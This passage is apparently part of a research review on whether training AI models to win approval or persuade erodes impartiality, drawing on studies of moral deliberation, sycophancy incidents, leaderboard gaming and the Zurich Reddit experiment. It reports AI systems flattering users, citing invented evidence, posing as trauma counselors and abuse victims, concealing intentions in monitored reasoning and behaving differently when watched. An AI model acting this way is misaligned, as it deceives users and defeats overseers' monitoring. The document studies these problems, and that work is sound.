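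On balance, the evidence suggests that reasons improve how a model extends its training to new situations, as long as nothing rewards the model for ignoring them. It is still unknown whether impartial reasons would resist an opposing reward better than American ones. Testing this would require training a model on a fourth constitution, based on equal concern, and then training it further with listeners who reward unfair plans.

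### How far to trust written reasoning

The 92% figure comes from an AI judge that read what the models wrote, so it describes their written reasoning. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. A model might accurately record a biased process, much as the human debaters sincerely came to believe the side they had to argue. It might also write down a careful argument that played no part in producing its answer. The courtroom prosecutor that promised to make no false claims and then cited an invented letter could be an example of either.

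When a model does make bad arguments for ignoring its rules, Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use them to detect, during training, that the model is learning to break those rules.

The absence of bad arguments is much weaker evidence, and is getting weaker. *Monitoring monitorability* (2025) described most leading models as "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", meaning that a reader could usually tell from their reasoning and actions what they were doing. In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. But in December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before their release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

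One of these properties is that models need to write out their working to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports figures from AISI in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Choosing the plan that pleases the clinic's two largest groups is much easier than solving these problems, so a model could presumably choose it without writing anything about votes, then write an explanation that mentions only medical need.

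Models have also had trouble controlling what their reasoning contains. When AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models given this instruction and has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces both changes to ordinary progress. Better pretraining and some design changes help models reason without writing, and reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects that monitoring models by reading their written reasoning will become harder as they become more capable.

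Rewarding reasoning that looks impartial may not solve this, because the reasoning then becomes another statement written for an audience. Howe and Carroll cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalizing models for the contents of their reasoning can teach them to hide their intentions and misbehave anyway.

Tests of conduct avoid some of these problems, because the clinic's money goes to one service or another whatever the model writes. But according to 凤凰网, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. So asking a model to divide a budget with no audience is a good test of its values only if the model cannot tell that researchers will look at the result.

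## How moral judgments shift when models deliberate together

Researchers have also compared the moral judgments AI models reach alone with those they reach after discussion. These studies show what happens when models exchange moral reasons without being rewarded for winning. Because the researchers did not train the models, we can't learn from these studies how rewarding persuasion affects a model's values.

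### Accepting more harm after discussion

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Anita Keshmirian, Razan Baltaji and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Working alone, each model wrote an argument and rated how acceptable a decision was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus. Each copy then gave a final rating in private.

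Some dilemmas involved direct harm, such as a doctor poisoning a patient who plans to infect many other people. All six models rated such harm as more acceptable after discussion. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and by 5.2 for Gemma 3, though the effect for GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three. If a model working alone would rate a decision above 4 a fifth of the time, discussion would raise that to 31% at GPT-4.1's rate or 57% at Gemma 3's. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when the doctor presses a switch.

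The researchers print one conversation in full. It is about a wartime dilemma in which a doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children, or on both if the parent refuses to choose. The first copy of the model rated choosing a child at 2 and the second rated it at 3. Their ratings then rose together, reaching 6 by the fifth round, and one copy gave a 7 in private. Few new arguments appeared after the second round. The copies mostly praised and repeated each other's points and suggested that a higher rating might be warranted.

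An emotion classifier labeled 33% of group arguments as mainly expressing approval, compared with 12% of solo arguments. The private ratings were not fully independent, because each copy of the model had the whole discussion in its context when it gave its final rating.

The direction of the shift depended on the group's makeup. According to the researchers' poster, pairs of different models became less accepting of harm, although pairs whose models differed in size became more accepting. Two copies of the same model instructed to reason from moral duties also became more accepting, but when one copy reasoned from duties and its partner was utilitarian, the pair became less accepting. As in the human experiments, exchanging reasons doesn't seem to favor any single moral principle.

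### Equal concern and willingness to harm

Becoming more willing to harm one person for the sake of many is different from becoming more impartial. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that Guy Kahane and colleagues published in 2018, measures the two separately. People rate their agreement with each of its nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

Five statements measure impartial beneficence, which is equal concern for everyone's well-being, even when this means personal sacrifice. One of them, according to Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when donating it would greatly help others. Four other statements measure instrumental harm, which is the willingness to hurt some people if this produces a greater good.

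Only impartial beneficence is evidence of impartiality. A parent at the clinic might accept harm to the dialysis patients because the parent's own family would gain. Someone else might give every patient equal weight and still think it wrong to kill one patient so that two others could use the machine. Even impartial beneficence is an imperfect measure for models, because a model has no money to donate and can agree with the statement about donations without giving anything up.

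### A reported rise in impartiality

Keshmirian and colleagues used this scale to investigate why groups accepted more harm. They report that impartial beneficence rose significantly in groups across all six models combined, but their estimates for the individual models seem to contradict this. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between groups and models working alone.

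| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 | +3.35* |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15* | +1.67* |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36* | +1.63* |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 | +1.43* |
| Qwen3 | +0.12 | −0.43 |
| QwQ | −0.77* | +2.61* |

In the researchers' equation for their main analysis, a positive number means higher ratings in groups, and their main results follow this convention. The instructions in the appendix use the usual agreement scale, with 7 meaning strong agreement. If the results are read this way, discussion made three models less impartial and had no clear effect on the other three, while five of the six became more willing to cause harm. It is hard to see how these estimates could combine into a significant rise in impartial beneficence.

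The signs may be wrong, however, because the researchers describe some negative estimates as increases when discussing another questionnaire, including −0.363 for QwQ and −0.868 for Llama 3.3. If the signs are reversed throughout the table, impartial beneficence rose in most models but willingness to harm fell, which fits poorly with the main finding. If they are reversed only in the first column, both rose.

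Another check in the appendix doesn't resolve this. Human readers rated how utilitarian a sample of the models' arguments were. Their ratings tended to rise with the models' scores on the other kinds of dilemma, but fall with their scores on the instrumental harm statements. That result covers only six arguments, so it could easily be chance.

The published abstract still lists "enhanced impartiality" as one explanation for the shift. The poster describes GPT-4.1 as more impartial in groups, although the table gives an estimate of −1.15 for GPT-4.1. Neither the abstract nor the poster's tables include a figure for impartial beneficence.

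The study therefore gives good evidence that groups of identical models accept more direct harm in these dilemmas, but it does not establish that discussion made any model more impartial. Taken at face value, the individual estimates suggest that discussion made models less impartial. Each model's average ratings, alone and in groups, would show whether it did.

### Who changes their mind

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose cases that had divided the forum's users. The models could blame the writer, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

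In one format, two models gave their verdicts simultaneously. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The table shows the share of all dilemmas on which each model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Changes by the first model | Changes by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 33.3% |
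| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 appears very resistant to changing its judgments here, but when the models took turns and Claude spoke first, it agreed immediately in nearly 90% of cases. Claude agreed immediately in only about 40% of cases when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated how much a model's verdict depended on the verdicts other models had already given in the same round. Each earlier model that chose a verdict made the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing it 9.2 times higher. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have had a 50% chance of blaming the writer, one earlier model blaming the writer would raise that chance to about 90%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, which is almost no effect.

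The order in which the models spoke also affected whom they blamed. When all three models took turns, they cleared more than 70% of the writers if GPT-4.1 went first and Claude third, but this effect disappeared if Claude went second. The facts of each conflict were the same in either order, so an impartial group should have reached the same verdicts. The other people in these conflicts also had no chance to give their side, like the clinic's absent patients.

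The models' instructions mattered too. They normally told a model to put finding the correct verdict first. When the researchers told models to put convincing their opponent first, the models changed their verdicts less often and reached agreement less often. This was a change of instructions, not of training, but it resembles the difference between people who argue to persuade and people who argue to reach a consensus. (All three models are now old, and none of them reasoned at length before answering, so newer models may behave differently.)

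### Which moral arguments spread

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also examined the values behind the verdicts. Another model read each explanation and picked up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini put more emphasis on empathy and constructive dialogue.

When a model changed its verdict, it sometimes adopted a value that only its opponent had used before. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty. GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy and understanding.

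The researchers counted a value as adopted only when a model changed its verdict. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict when the models answered simultaneously, so its values had more opportunities to spread. A stubborn speaker can dominate a discussion this way without having the best reasons, so the result doesn't mean that arguments from liberty were better.

Models that began by disagreeing and later agreed came to cite more similar values. Similarity rose by 30% to 60% in those debates, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. Shared values might have led the models to agree, but a model could also have switched its verdict first and then used its opponent's reasons to explain the change.

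*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked at whether some kinds of speaker win debates more often. The researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. Pairs of personas that disagreed about one of 131 relationship conflicts then debated it for up to five turns.

Left-wing libertarian personas were the most successful, keeping their original position more often and reaching agreement faster. Authoritarian personas on both the left and right debated longer and were less successful. Every political group relied mainly on logic, but left-wing libertarians used more emotional appeals and authoritarians appealed more to credibility and authority.

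Appeals to authority may have failed because they carry little weight with people who don't already accept that authority, which would support the hopeful prediction. But the same AI model played both sides, and the left-wing libertarians may have won because the model was biased toward their politics. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the personas differed in both their positions and their arguments. Researchers would need to give the same position to different personas and vary only the argument.

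### Choosing without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows which position in society they will occupy. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer turned this into an experiment in which people had to agree on a rule for distributing income before learning their own income class. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents.

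Human and AI groups both favored maximizing overall income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst off, but the AI groups did so much more uniformly. For the clinic plans compared earlier, guaranteeing each patient a gain of at least 4 would rule out plan A, which has the highest total but gives the dialysis patient only 1. Plan B would then win because its total is higher than plan C's.

The AI groups settled on this impartial rule, which is encouraging. But much of the impartiality came from the veil of ignorance, because agents that aren't told their own position can't favor it. A model trained to persuade, by contrast, has information about who its listeners are. The judgments also varied significantly with the underlying model and the language the researchers used to describe the agents, although neither should affect what is fair.

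### Testing impartiality before and after training

None of the training experiments described earlier measured a model's impartiality before and after training it to persuade, debate or build consensus, so there is still no direct test of whether such training makes models more impartial.

The Oxford scale could be part of such a test. Marraffini and colleagues adapted it for AI models by correcting for known biases in how models answer and by writing many more statements. Most of the 15 models they tested strongly favored impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. That leaves little room for training to raise the impartial beneficence score, so the scale would probably be better at detecting a loss of impartiality than a gain. Researchers should report the two parts separately, because a model that became more willing to hurt people could get a higher combined score without becoming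 more impartial.

They would also need to test what models do. Suppose developers train several copies of a model to write clinic plans. Pensioners judge half the copies, and shift workers judge the other half. Before and after training, each copy divides money between pensioners and shift workers with equal needs, and nobody judges the result. The favoritism score is

g = x − y,

where x is the percentage that goes to the group that judges that copy in training and y is the percentage that goes to the other group. Using both groups as judges prevents a preference that the model already had from looking like an effect of training.

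A control copy should receive the same amount of training on something that involves no audience, such as mathematics problems with an answer key. If average favoritism rose from 2 to 20 points in the persuasion-trained copies and from 2 to 5 in the control, the effect of persuasion training would be

(20 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 15 points.

An equal split would score zero even if it ignored need, so the researchers should also make each group's illness more serious in turn and check that its share rises. They could then add families who have not yet moved to the town, since none of them could have judged any of the copies.

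## Evidence from deployed systems

Far more people judge commercial AI models than take part in any experiment. In 2025, outsiders got an unusually close look at an update to ChatGPT, a contest for votes on a public leaderboard, and a secret experiment on Reddit. Community Notes, described earlier, is another deployed system that seeks approval. All of these show what real listeners reward, though nobody measured a model's impartiality in any of them.

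### An update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. "Sycophancy" is the usual term for agreeing with users to please them.

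OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

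An invented example shows how this could happen. Someone wants to quit a job after one bad day. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the rewards are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

Flattery earns more once w is above one third. The main signal still prefers honesty, but it no longer decides the outcome.

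The ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction. That reaction was a weak check, because user approval can't reveal a fault that users like.

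OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions by Sunday because of what it had seen, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavior problems block a launch even when its metrics were good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. By November 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card*, its safety review also covered emotional reliance on ChatGPT and conversations with people who might be experiencing delusions or mania. But in October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report, described OpenAI as still working to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

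ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, from every culture, but each user rated answers written for that user alone. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, the model's communication with each user was private. Users could look up some facts, but nobody else was in the conversation to dispute the answers.

### Winning votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers advertise their rankings, so they have a strong incentive to build models that voters like.

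Arena's own researchers looked at what wins votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features such as length and formatting to the formula behind the rankings. With length alone, and leaving out a rescaling step, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz)), where z = (Lₐ − L_b) / (Lₐ + L_b).

Here a and b are the models' strengths, Lₐ and L_b are the lengths of their answers, and γ is how strongly voters favor length. Suppose two models are equally strong, one writes 600 words, the other writes 200, and γ is 1. Then z is 0.5, and the longer answer wins about 62% of the time. Estimating γ separately keeps longer answers from inflating a model's estimated strength.

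Length mattered more than any of the formatting features. After the researchers controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

Arena later added emojis and tone to its analysis, using an AI model to label each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. They lost even to very negative answers, probably because some users ask chatbots to make fun of them. These are correlations, and positive answers may also be better in other ways.

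In April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of its model Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but users of the public version noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style. In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers in these contests were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version also dropped in the rankings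 when LMArena controlled for tone and style.

A developer can also adapt to voters without training on their votes, by testing many versions and keeping the most popular. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In their simulation, publishing only the best of many versions raised a model's score by 50 to 100 points (the paper gives both figures). Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation's assumptions were arbitrary. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

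Arena added that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to the model. That is true only if whatever wins votes counts as an improvement, which Arena's own work on style gives reason to doubt. Singh and colleagues also found that when they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the test has only 500 questions and was scored by an AI judge. Even so, the models had learned to please a particular kind of judge more than they had improved in general.

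Arena's voters come from the general public, and they can compare two answers, which gives them more information than a single answer would. But each voter judges only answers to their own question, the two models never respond to each other, and checking an answer takes effort. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, people judging deliberately flawed answers penalized them less for factual errors than for being too short or ungrammatical.

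xAI's Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, followed a similar pattern. xAI used AI models as judges to train it on qualities that no program can verify, then quietly tested it on live traffic for two weeks. Users preferred it to the previous version in 64.78% of blind comparisons, and it topped the public leaderboard. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* reports that it scored 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the version, on xAI's own measure of sycophancy, where lower is better. Grok 4 had scored 0.07, according to a summary of xAI's figures on DEV Community, a site for programmers. The same summary says that Grok 4.1 invented far fewer facts, so users may have preferred it for good reasons and either tolerated the flattery or not noticed it.

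### Invented lives on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there.

In their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers report that they randomly assigned each post to one of three methods for generating a reply. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B saw only the post. In the second, the models also received another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on past replies that had won deltas. Each method produced 16 drafts, an AI judge compared them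 in a knockout tournament, and the researchers posted the winner on the forum after a short delay.

| Source of the reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI models that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI models that also saw personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| GPT-4o trained on winning replies | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The human figure includes many casual commenters, but the first two methods also did better than about 96% of the forum's most successful regular debaters. Using personal details added almost nothing, much as tailoring added little in Hackenburg's experiments. Imitating past winners did worst of the three AI methods, although this may be partly because it used a single model. The figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which could have distorted the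 results if the replies affected whether people deleted their posts.

According to the forum moderators' post announcing the experiment, which the AI Incident Database reprints as *META* (2025), the AI accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. A researcher had reviewed every reply for harmful content before it appeared, and had approved the ones that used these identities.

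In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed the 1,532 replies that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. An AI model labeled the replies, and the researchers checked samples. According to these labels, 43% of the replies claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or nationality, 65% appealed to personal experience, and three quarters cited outside sources. Nearly all the replies made some kind of authority claim, whereas earlier studies of the forum found none in most human counterarguments.

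These figures don't show that the inventions made replies more persuasive, because Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare replies that won deltas with those that failed. The accounts also had instructions not to prioritize ethical considerations, so the false identities can't be attributed to the tournament alone. But the tournament selected for persuasiveness and evidently did not filter them out.

This audience had a better chance to argue back than ChatGPT's users or Arena's voters. Anyone on the forum could reply, and its members go there to test arguments. In one discussion the researchers print, a comment won a delta with a warning that paying physics teachers more would make English teachers resentful, and someone objected in another comment that the resentment would be the English teachers' fault. Open argument can expose a weak reason, but it is much less useful against a claim to be a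 trauma counselor, which nobody can check on an anonymous forum. The researchers say no user ever suspected that the accounts were AI. Also, only the poster decided whether to award the delta, even when the opinion was about other people.

The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified this and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They also said that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" their ethics commission had approved to personalized ones without consulting the commission again. OpenAI, they added, had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler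 calls the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen.

The university gave the lead investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university later said the researchers had decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also condemned the study in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but defended similar experiments done openly.

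A later study, *I understand your perspective* (2026), avoided the deception by simulating the conversations. Paid raters read AI replies to r/ChangeMyView posts alongside human comments that had changed someone's mind. They found the AI replies more agreeable and strongly preferred them. But the raters hadn't written the posts, so their preference doesn't show that the AI replies would have changed the posters' minds.

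### When the judge is a party to the dispute

These cases are few, and most attracted attention because something went wrong. A company has little reason to publish a long account of a popular, harmless update. Each case also combined several changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the behavior came from rewarding or selecting for approval. Broader surveys at least avoid the first problem.

Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published a study in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta real requests for personal advice. Human respondents had told the advice seekers they were in the right 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often, according to the Korean site Prism Agenda. The researchers also used about 2,000 stories from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" in which most commenters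 had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Training an AI on their approval would therefore favor the answers that made them less fair to the other person.

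How often Claude flatters users varies by topic. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to examine conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in only 9% of them, according to a 2026 passage quoted by Willison. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships, where there is usually another person whose side Claude doesn't hear, and 38% for those about spirituality. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский reports on another Stanford study, which tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but agreeing too readily with users was one of three that had grown worse.

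None of these surveys compared a model before and after training on users' approval, so they can't show how much the training contributed. But they do show why approval from single users is a poor test of whether a model can justify itself to everyone. If two sisters quarrel over who should look after their father and each asks a chatbot about it, the chatbot can tell each of them that she has done her share and get a thumbs-up from both. If both had to rate the same answer, the chatbot would need to give one that each could accept in front of the other, though their father, who has the most at stake, would still not get to rate it.
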